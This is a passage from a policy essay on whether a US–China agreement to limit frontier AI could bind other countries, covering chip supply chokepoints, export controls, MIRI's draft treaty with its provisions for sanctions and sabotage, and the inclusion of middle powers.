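| Six-month pause in training | Probably none | The outsider probably would not catch up in time. |
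| Cap on training for decades | Every country that has enough chips or could get them | The outsider eventually overtakes the parties. |

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that a hotline needs only one official with authority on each side, and that it would enforce itself because both countries are vulnerable to the same accidents. The claim about enforcement is a little optimistic, since a government may still prefer to hide an embarrassing accident. But a third country cannot stop the hotline from working by staying out.

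The rule on nuclear weapons is similar. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither government made its 2024 pledge conditional on the other's. Each thought the rule sensible for its own forces, and Pakistan's absence does not make it less sensible for China. A rule covering all weapons that use AI would be different, because many more countries and some armed groups can build or buy such weapons.

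A ban on releasing dangerous models is much more vulnerable, because a single open-weight release would defeat it. But few developers matter today, and a two-country ban would have made a difference last summer. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 57 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Motif 3, which Kan and colleagues call the best open-weight model from outside China, scored 47. If both governments had forbidden open releases above Motif's level, the best model the public could download would have been noticeably weaker. How long a ban would have this effect depends mainly on South Korea. Its government competition requires entrants to publish their technical components, so the next strong Korean model may well be open too.

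Whether a two-country cap on training can work depends most on how long it has to last. Unless Motif's own figure is right, no outsider seems able to catch up within six months, even on the more generous estimates of Korean progress. Several might catch up within five years if they can get chips. For a cap lasting decades, the United States and China would need practically everyone else to take part.

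### Whether binding the two is enough

One reply to the whole argument is that an agreement between the United States and China is worth having even if nobody else follows it. The two countries have about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, and each regards the other as its most dangerous competitor. If an agreement makes both more careful, it reduces the largest source of risk.

MacCarthy and Schonander defend a modest two-country arrangement in which technical experts from both governments would meet regularly and share what they know about testing models and preventing misuse. Neither side would make concessions in exchange for the other's, so neither would lose anything if a third country did nothing. They report that two other analysts want more ambitious agreements. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on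 American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, including on the use of AI by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals go beyond what the next round of talks can achieve.

Sceptics such as McBride and Thierer argue that restraint has drawbacks even when both rivals accept it, because states cheat when their security is at stake and an American company that holds back loses ground to everyone who does not. As evidence, they mention China's refusal to sign a non-binding document on military AI. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because China did join the nuclear pledge, which was also non-binding. Their point about companies losing ground is stronger, but it applies only to agreements that hold companies back. They call dialogue on AI safety wise, and their views on a hotline or an exchange of testing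 methods are close to those of MacCarthy and Schonander.

The main disagreement is over whether a temporary delay is worth the sacrifices it requires. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. For defending against cyberattacks, even a few months can be useful. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. By July the scheme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries. Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months, so defenders with early access to the closed models have about that long to make repairs before anyone can download a similar model. A two-country ban on releases would give them more time, but only until a developer in a third country published a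 model of its own.

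## The case that control of chip supply makes a two-country deal global

The case for chip control is that a developer in a third country can't publish a powerful model without the chips to train one. If nobody will sell an outsider enough AI chips, it matters little what the outsider has or hasn't promised. The French company in Abu Dhabi, for example, would never get the 35,000 H100s it needs to begin.

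Scher and colleagues have worked out the most detailed version of this approach, though they think a halt observed by only two countries would fail. In their plan, only the United States and China need to sign at first, but the controls on chips would affect everyone. In a post about countries that stay out, their institute, MIRI, argues that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker" if the members control the equipment that makes chips, watch large data centres and check what the chips in them are doing.

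MIRI assumes that close allies of the US and China, some of which are supplier states, would join a deal led by the two powers. MIRI thinks it would then be "virtually impossible" for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI chips.

### Why it matters that both powers refuse

The US government can already refuse to let Nvidia sell to a particular country, but it cannot stop that country from asking China for chips instead. Chinese chips are weaker and harder to get, so the buyer may have to wait. Even so, a government that expects Chinese chips in a few years has less reason to accept American conditions now. As long as the US and China are rivals, each can gain by selling to countries the other refuses. China, for example, would earn money and perhaps an ally.

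The chips available to an outsider come from four places:

chips available = chips it already has + chips it makes + purchases from the American-led supply chain + purchases from China

The United States alone can block only purchases from its own supply chain. If China also refuses to sell, an outsider is limited to the chips it already has and those it can make. MIRI expects the existing stock to lose value as chips break and become obsolete. Breakage would help the agreement, but obsolescence would help less than MIRI suggests. A chip becomes obsolete because better ones replace it, but if the members have frozen AI development, an old chip can still help an outsider reach the level at which they stopped.

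Smuggling would also become harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The Chinese government has had little reason to stop a trade that benefits its own companies. Under the agreement, it would have to account for those chips and help prevent their resale.

All this requires a common export policy, which the two governments are far from having. American chip controls are aimed at China, and the September talks on AI did not cover export controls. Each government would also lose sales and influence by refusing a buyer, and would suspect the other of secretly supplying its friends. Many of the mechanisms in the draft agreement are meant to address that suspicion.

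### How the draft agreement controls chips

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep records, coordinate inspections and adjust the technical limits, subject to a veto by either country. Scher and colleagues expect that other countries with leverage over AI might get seats on the council. Until then, other states that join the agreement could attend the council's discussions if invited, but could not vote.

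The council could even amend the agreement without asking the other parties. A country that joined, such as South Korea, would be accepting in advance any amendments the United States and China later agreed on.

The Technical Body would track AI chips from the manufacture of their memory and processors, through testing and assembly, to installation in a declared data centre. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Moving chips after that would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Because these rules would apply in both countries, China and the United States could each check that the other's factories were not secretly supplying an ally.

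Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. But the council would have to approve each transfer of chip-making equipment unanimously, even between members, because a country could join, build up its own factories and then leave.

The draft's presumption of denial, which rules out sales to outsiders unless there is a special reason to allow them, applies to this equipment as well as to AI chips. Members could sell outsiders more ordinary chips, but the Technical Body would have to authorise and track any sale of chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. These sales would not face a presumption of denial, but the body could still refuse them, which would threaten much more of an outsider's economy than losing AI chips would.

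China would not accept Taiwan as a state party, so Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear sites, under an agreement that also includes the United States.

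### What members get, and what outsiders could still rent

A country that joined could keep using AI chips and running existing models. In return, it would have to put all but its smallest chip clusters in declared facilities. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would help show whether anyone was training a forbidden model. The Technical Body could also require devices that let the council switch chips off if it could not verify compliance. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

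The agreement would allow medium-sized training runs only with written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who would have to be physically present. If South Korea joined, a university in Seoul could need permission from two foreign governments to run an experiment, even if no other country had objected to it.

MIRI's post proposes further benefits for members, such as time on the coalition's computers for socially useful work and technical help for poorer countries. The agreement would also ban imports of AI services from countries outside it, partly because companies there could otherwise undercut members' companies that had to pay for monitoring.

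An outsider that could not buy chips might still rent them over the internet from a data centre in a member country. The draft does not forbid this at first, because inspectors would already be watching those chips for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues mention the stricter options of banning outsiders from renting chips in member countries, or also banning them from using members' AI models over the internet.

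A country that only wants to use AI would lose little by staying out of the agreement if it could still rent chips and pay for American models. Cutting off that access would give it a stronger reason to join, but would also take AI tools away from hospitals and businesses that never intended to train anything dangerous.

Outsiders would be harder to monitor than members, because only members would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours of a council decision. For outsiders, the coalition would depend on satellites, intercepted communications and informants. The draft says parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous projects in countries outside the agreement. MIRI concedes in its post that this monitoring would be expensive, especially early on, when there would be many outsiders to watch and few members to share the cost.

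### From sanctions to sabotage

Article XII of the draft covers cases where denial has failed. If there is credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, any party may take "protective actions" against it. Except in emergencies, milder steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. After that, a party could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre.

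The draft requires these actions to be necessary and proportionate, and to do as little harm to civilians as practical. A party may not use them to take territory or change a government. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the project has ended or the developer has surrendered the chips.

The threshold for such action is lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Under the draft, parties must assume that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The French company's run would easily qualify. Yet by 2025, according to an estimate MIRI cites, about 30 models had used more than ten times the limit, and none was a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better methods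 keep reducing the amount.

It is also unclear who would restrain the two most powerful members. The council reviews each protective action afterwards and can respond if a party has misused the article. But the council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

A state could not escape the restrictions by leaving the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still face protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea.

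### Other ways to attach conditions to chips

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes that the United States and China each decide against superintelligence, then make an agreement with each other and with other countries. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. His agreement would start with a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft, and would rely on the chips themselves for enforcement more than that draft does. Countries that signed would restrict exports of advanced hardware to those that did not.

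Chips could also carry locks like those that disable a stolen phone. A chip might run only for a fixed amount of computing before it needed a new licence, or connect only to other approved chips. Its reply to a coded message could also show roughly where it was. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the sender. Several governments could share control of the licences, and an outsider that already had the chips would still need permission to keep using them.

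Aguirre believes that current chips have the hardware for a first version of this system, but Scher and colleagues think a capable owner could probably get around today's protections. In late 2025 they estimated that secure versions were two to five years away. Until those exist, they want inspectors in the data centres. Outsiders would have no duty to admit those inspectors, and the owner of an older chip could refuse the software update that added a lock.

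In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a system that would allow frontier AI development to continue under supervision. An international agency would set safety standards and check whether countries follow them. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would prevent countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. It would begin with a registry that gave each chip its own number, then add records of who held the chip and random audits. Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to build.

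He argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But his agreement would build on existing export controls, which are mainly American. If China did not take part, a country that failed certification could still try to buy Chinese chips, so the argument for joint refusal applies to this design too.

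In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more indirect arrangement, in which a new organisation would certify whole jurisdictions rather than inspect individual companies or data centres. Belfield compares it with the international bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. Certified countries could withhold specialised hardware from uncertified ones and refuse to import goods made using AI from those places. Because this would affect what a country sells as well as what it buys, it could put pressure on a government that already had plenty of chips. However, it would do little about a secret military project that had nothing to sell.

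Suppose the French company planned its training run after one of these designs took effect, and neither France nor the United Arab Emirates had joined or been certified.

| Design | Could the company get the chips? | What if it found some and trained anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Probably not from a member. | Members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, destroy the data centre. |
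| Aguirre | Export restrictions would make it difficult. | The run is below the cap, but chips with locks might not work without a licence. |
| Belfield | Not from a country that follows the agreement. | The members could go on refusing to sell it chips. |
| Trager and colleagues | Not from countries that had adopted the export controls. | Certified countries could refuse goods made with its AI. |

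### Whether denial is coercion

Scher and colleagues present access to chips as an incentive to join, but a government that preferred to stay out might call it a threat. It would lose access to chips it can buy today, under rules that two foreign powers wrote and could change. Joint denial is both more effective and more coercive than American denial alone because it leaves that government with no other seller.

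MIRI can reply that the two powers would also be giving something up. *The Coalition* (2025) contrasts MIRI's plan with ordinary non-proliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous technology away from the wrong people. The plan would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. That makes it fairer in principle than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their weapons.

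The plan would still favour whoever was ahead when it began, because companies could keep running the models they had already trained. American developers could go on selling their stronger models, while their South Korean competitors could not train anything to match them.

The risk of force is a more serious objection than unfairness. A government that expects to lose its supply of chips has a reason to stockpile them, hide them or learn to make its own. If it succeeds, the coalition has little left to withhold, and if sanctions also fail, the coalition must either tolerate the project or attack it. The claim that outsiders need no legal duty is strong while the coalition only refuses to sell to them, but weak once it starts bombing them, because the country under attack may not have broken any rule.

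Scher and colleagues answer that governments have always acted against threats they consider grave enough, regardless of treaties. They mention the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence might attack a project with or without an agreement. The draft agreement gives leaders other steps to try first and limits what they may do. Scher and colleagues also think an explicit threat is more likely to deter a developer than a vague one, so that nobody has to carry it out.

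*The Coalition* gives a reason to doubt that last hope. It compares the plan to a wartime alliance, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, and argues that threats would not deter some powerful actors because they would want superintelligence too much. The coalition would therefore have to make them unable to build it. If that is right, some of the attacks in Article XII would probably take place.

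The strength of this answer depends on what leaders believe when they sign. If Washington and Beijing were both sure that a data centre in the Gulf was about to produce something that would kill everyone, they would consider destroying it anyway, and an agreed procedure would be better than none. But if leaders signed while only moderately worried, the agreement could make an attack more likely, because the parties promise not to retaliate against one another's protective actions. An American president thinking of bombing a country friendly to China currently has to consider how China would respond, and the draft would remove some of that restraint.

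The designs from Belfield and from Trager and colleagues rely on trade and supervision, so they carry less risk of war. They also offer less protection if a country gets the chips anyway. Someone who mainly worries about AI misuse might accept a few failures, much as the world has lived with nuclear weapons in India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Scher and colleagues would not, because they consider one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

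## The case for bringing other states in from the start

A coalition needs sanctions and threats mainly for countries that refuse its rules. To reduce the number of refusals, some officials and scholars want other countries to help write the rules before the United States and China settle them. They accept that the two powers may have to lead, but argue that outsiders will reliably follow only rules they helped make.

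There are two arguments for including other states from the start. The practical one is that some countries, perhaps a dozen, supply things the agreement can't do without. The other is about legitimacy and applies to nearly every country, because people who bear the risks and burdens of a rule should have a say in it even if they can't obstruct it.

### What supplier states could withhold

MIRI's plan assumes that the supplier states would join and enforce its rules on their own companies. A government that resented the rules could weaken them without openly rejecting them, by granting export licences quickly, investigating smuggling slowly and deciding doubtful cases in favour of its own companies.

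Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the dependence as mutual. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply wafers, specialised materials, memory and the machines that print circuits on chips, and they rely on American processors, models and cloud services. Brookings advises these "middle powers", countries with some influence but far less than the US or China, not to use their position as a threat, because that would invite a confrontation with Washington.

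Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, would use it more openly. In *The Wedding Photo in Beijing*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he complains that the two powers are settling terms for everyone "in a room everyone else is not in". Australia has spent years drafting AI safety principles, but Amir points out that these have no effect on American chip licences. He suggests that Australia form a bloc with Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore to negotiate jointly over export controls on chips like the H200.

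Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, and Brookings says they follow Washington's lead by default. But a US–China agreement would require more of them than Pax Silica does. South Korea, for example, might have to give up some chip sales and stop its own developers from catching up.

### Who bears the risks and costs

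Barbados has no comparable leverage, since it makes neither AI chips nor frontier models. It could still suffer if a model made elsewhere went wrong. On 23 November its prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted an AI safety summit in Bridgetown with the United Nations. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off the company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also said that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them.

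UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said at the summit that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Other governments have already made concessions to fit rules they did not write. Siddharth Yadav and Elizabeth Heyes of ORF Middle East, a branch of an Indian think tank, describe how India, the Gulf states and several South-East Asian countries planned their AI strategies around American efforts to keep advanced chips from China. After Washington cleared H200 sales to Chinese companies in May, the two wrote that these governments might reasonably ask what they had gained from their concessions. They see a stronger case for India and the Gulf states to work together as part of a "third pole" in AI.

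Some Chinese scholars also object to a purely bilateral arrangement. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in May that AI governance must include the Global South and not become a closed club of a few technological powers, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also said that China would not passively accept rules defined by the United States alone. Brazil or Indonesia could raise the same objection to rules defined only by the United States and China.

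It is harder to show that having a say in the rules makes anyone comply with them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies volunteered to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Several still have not, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Companies are not governments, but the case suggests that those who freely agree to a rule may still not follow it when nobody checks.

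### What other countries are doing meanwhile

At this year's UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The day before many of them spoke, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

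France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Under the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down, including during training. Governments promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns. Both groups promise to share information about serious incidents and work out common methods for testing models.

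The Call began with six governments, including France, Canada and the Netherlands, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. It "remains open to new endorsements", according to the Canadian prime minister's office. Japan and the United Kingdom were on the Dutch government's list by the next day. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

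Joining the Call is easy partly because it commits signatories to little. They promise outside testing only "where appropriate", and the Call sets no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market. If the signatory governments imposed that requirement, the Call would start to affect companies that had never signed it.

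The United Nations has a much larger forum, but it imposes no duties. All 193 member states took part in the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. A separate panel of 40 experts gives the dialogue evidence but deliberately makes no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

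Guterres wants something firmer, and in Bridgetown he urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent oversight and help for countries that could not otherwise take part. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies building these systems must be accountable too, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to take up the proposal.

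China is setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, probably China and the 28 partner countries mentioned earlier. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

| Initiative | Who takes part | What they have to do | United States and China |
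|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | Keep political promises on testing, incidents and shutdown | Neither signed at the launch. |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | Nothing beyond discussion | Both are members. |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members | Cooperate on developing and using AI | China leads it, and the United States is outside. |

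So the two powers meet in the forum that places no obligations on them, and neither takes part in the one with written promises about frontier models. They are also competing for the other countries. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department warning partners that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that have conflicting requirements. Reuters, which reported on the draft in August, could not establish whether the department would send it. Kazakhstan had already joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. While this rivalry lasts, a country may be able to get a better offer from one power by threatening to join the other.

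### When a country would join

A government deciding whether to join a US–China agreement would compare what it gains inside with what it could achieve outside. In simplified form, it joins if:

A + P > q × I

A is the value of the chips a state can use under monitoring, beyond what it could get as an outsider. P is the cost of the penalties it avoids by joining. I is the value of developing AI independently, and q is the chance that nobody stops it from doing so. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

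| | A | P | I | q | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with no AI industry | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Country with a leading developer | 30 | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |

The first country joins, and would do so even if it were certain that nobody would stop it from developing AI independently, because independent development is worth only 5 to it. The second stays out and would join only if q fell below 0.4, so the coalition would need to convince it that an independent project had more than a 60 per cent chance of being stopped.

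The coalition could raise the value of joining by threatening heavier penalties. Raising the penalty P from 10 to 25, for example, brings that value to 55. But a country that joins under threat has a reason to cheat as soon as the threat weakens, so the coalition has to keep the threat credible for as long as the agreement lasts.

Giving the country a say could have a similar effect without the threat. Suppose lasting access to chips would be worth 60 to it, but it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the two powers will keep their terms, so A is 30. If a seat on the governing council raises its confidence to 80 per cent, A rises to 48 and the value of joining to 58, so it joins. India and the Gulf states might well reason this way, having watched American chip policy change in May.

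A seat may not be enough to persuade a supplier state with a leading developer to join. The coalition would hesitate to punish a country whose factories it needed, so P might be only 2, and q might rise to 0.7. Staying out would then be worth 70, while joining would be worth 50 even with the seat, so the coalition would have to offer more. South Korea is the closest real example, though nobody knows what numbers its government would use.

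Countries can also improve their prospects outside the agreement by cooperating. In August, Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal for mid-sized economies to pool computing power, energy, talent and data and build competitive frontier models together. A joint project would be worth more than most national ones and harder to stop, because sanctions would have to hit several countries at once. The US and China could probably bring these countries in with smaller concessions before such a project existed.

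The comparison leaves out how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is. A government that thought it would kill everyone would give I a much lower value, perhaps a negative one. The comparison also leaves out whether outsiders could still rent chips. If they could, A might be only 1 for the country with no AI industry, and without penalties it would stay out. That would do little harm unless a company like the French one wanted to build a data centre there.

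The practical argument also leaves out fairness. In the first example, the country with no AI industry joins whether or not anyone consults it, so the argument gives the two powers no reason to consult it. If Barbados should have a say, the reason must be that its people are affected.

### What more parties would cost

The usual reply is that every additional party slows the talks, weakens the terms and adds a possible veto. If each government had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a strict limit on training, whatever the others did, two governments would both accept it about 90 per cent of the time. Twenty would all accept it about 36 per cent of the time, and 193 almost never. Real governments influence one another, so the effect is probably smaller, but a rule that needs everyone's agreement still gets harder to pass as the group grows.

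The AI summit in New Delhi in February, which drew delegates from more than 100 countries, fits this pattern. According to IAPS, the final declaration relied largely on aspirational language from earlier UN resolutions and did not mention frontier AI, which the declarations from two earlier summits had covered. The size of the meeting was only part of the reason. India had wanted to focus on practical uses of AI, and the American delegation rejected global governance outright. The Paris Call began with only six governments, and they did not agree on limits either.

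A larger group would also want different things. In the consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Participants in Bridgetown proposed giving countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of chips. The two powers could offer these pools to countries that accept the rules, and inspectors could monitor the chips. But there would be more sites to inspect, and the negotiators would have to agree on who pays.

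Speed is a serious problem if the agreement is meant to halt development. Guterres's one-year timetable is ambitious for the United Nations, but it is longer than the roughly eight months by which South Korea seemed to trail the American leaders last summer. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective rules. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic even between those two countries, and would start with narrow matters such as testing methods and communication about incidents.

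Voting rules could remove some of the vetoes. Brookings recommends that middle powers approve the main decisions in a joint AI project by a large majority, so that no single member can block them. Washington and Beijing would be very unlikely to let others outvote them on limits for their own laboratories, but they might accept majority votes on lesser questions, such as how to divide chips or which inspectors to appoint.

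### Starting with two and admitting others

A compromise is for the United States and China to agree first and admit others in stages. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposes this for the two countries' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. He would extend it to other nuclear powers, including the United Kingdom, France and Russia, and bring it into the United Nations. Such pledges are fairly easy to extend because they do not depend on one another.

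A limit on training would be harder to extend to other countries, because later members would have to stop trying to catch up, under terms that the US and China had written while ahead. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the council to add members, but once an agreement works without a country, the founders have less reason to give that country a seat. A government that expects this may prefer to build its own industry first. The founders could make the offer of a seat more credible by writing the conditions for one into the original text and setting a date when new members could reopen its terms.

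Admitting countries in stages can also reward delay. If each reluctant country gets a better offer than the last, countries have a reason to hold out. Giving early members priority access to chips would help, though it might annoy poorer countries that needed longer to prepare.

The order in which the two governments bring in other states also matters. A deal that relies on withholding chips needs the supplier states' cooperation before it takes effect, so those states should help draft it. Countries with strong AI developers come next, since they have the most to gain by staying out. On the practical argument alone, everyone else could wait. The two governments could still consult them through the UN dialogue in May 2027 without delaying their own talks. Consultation would be less than Mottley is asking for, because the two powers could listen to her objections and sign the text anyway.

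## Whether the United States and China control the supply of AI chips

Withholding AI chips from outsiders works only if the United States and China can decide who gets them. Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips, but a Taiwanese company makes them using Dutch machines with German mirrors. The Taiwanese company also joins the chips to memory that usually comes from South Korea. The two countries would need all these suppliers to follow their rules, or at least enough suppliers that an outsider could not manage with the rest.

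### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and other American companies, including Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the rest. They rely on specialised design software, mostly from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American.

A factory then prints the design onto discs of silicon called wafers, using lithography machines that project the pattern with ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and lasers for these machines, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. In 2025 ASML sold 48 EUV machines and 279 of an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). A factory can make fairly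 advanced chips with DUV machines by printing some layers in several passes, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

Other machines coat, etch and inspect the wafers. The last main step, packaging, joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

| Step | Main suppliers | Approximate share in 2025 | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
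| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Nearly all outside China | United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | All | Netherlands |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss | All | Germany |
| Etching, deposition and inspection machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Most | United States and Japan |
| Machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals | Tokyo Electron | 90 per cent | Japan |
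| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC | 90 per cent | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | 80 per cent together | South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron | 20 per cent | United States |
| Packaging of AI chips | TSMC | Most | Taiwan |

Most of the chokepoints are therefore in third countries, and none are in China. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but it still makes most of its best chips in Taiwan.

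This makes the United States look weaker than it is. Making a chip takes every step in the table, so a single refusal can stop it if nobody else can do that step. If the United Arab Emirates wanted to build its own chip factory, it would need American machines as well as ASML's, so the United States could block the factory on its own, even if the Dutch were willing to sell. South Korea is a harder case, because Samsung already has working factories with EUV machines.

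Finished chips are simpler still. Nvidia is an American company and needs its government's permission to export its best products, wherever TSMC makes them.

### How American law applies to a Taiwanese factory

Washington's main tool for goods that never enter the United States is the foreign direct product rule. Suppose TSMC makes an AI chip in Taiwan for a company in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, would ask roughly three questions:

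1. Is the chip on the American control list? For AI chips this depends mainly on how much calculation they can do.
2. Did TSMC make it with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential machines are products of that technology? Practically every advanced plant meets this test, because all of them use American machines.
3. Is the chip going to a country or company that the rule covers?

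If the answer is yes each time, TSMC needs an American licence, although neither TSMC nor its customer is American.

The rule covers a much wider range of goods for some blacklisted companies. In October 2023 the Bureau added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to this group, 13 entities in all. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, would now need a licence before sending these companies chips, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a note from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

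A foreign company that ignores the rule risks fines and, more seriously, the loss of American machines, spare parts and software. The threat works. After Washington widened the rule in 2020 to cover goods made for the Chinese company Huawei, TSMC stopped shipping chips to Huawei that September, although no treaty required Taiwan to stop the shipments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to more chipmaking machines and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan, on the understanding that the main suppliers among the exempted countries would impose similar controls themselves. Allies with strong controls of their own thus kept the right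 to regulate their companies, at least formally.

### Rationing chips to most of the world

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which came closer to what a global agreement would need. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including all four supplier states, could buy American AI chips fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off. More than 100 other countries, among them India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, could buy a limited number.

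The basic allowance was about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027. Companies could get more if they met American security standards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* described the rule as offering the best chips and models to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

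The diffusion rule shows that the United States believed it could ration chips worldwide without a treaty. But the ration was far too large for the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. With 50,000 H100s, a developer could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. The French company's much larger run in Abu Dhabi would take only about 70 days on the same number of chips. To enforce a low limit, the two powers would have to refuse nearly all sales or monitor how buyers used the chips.

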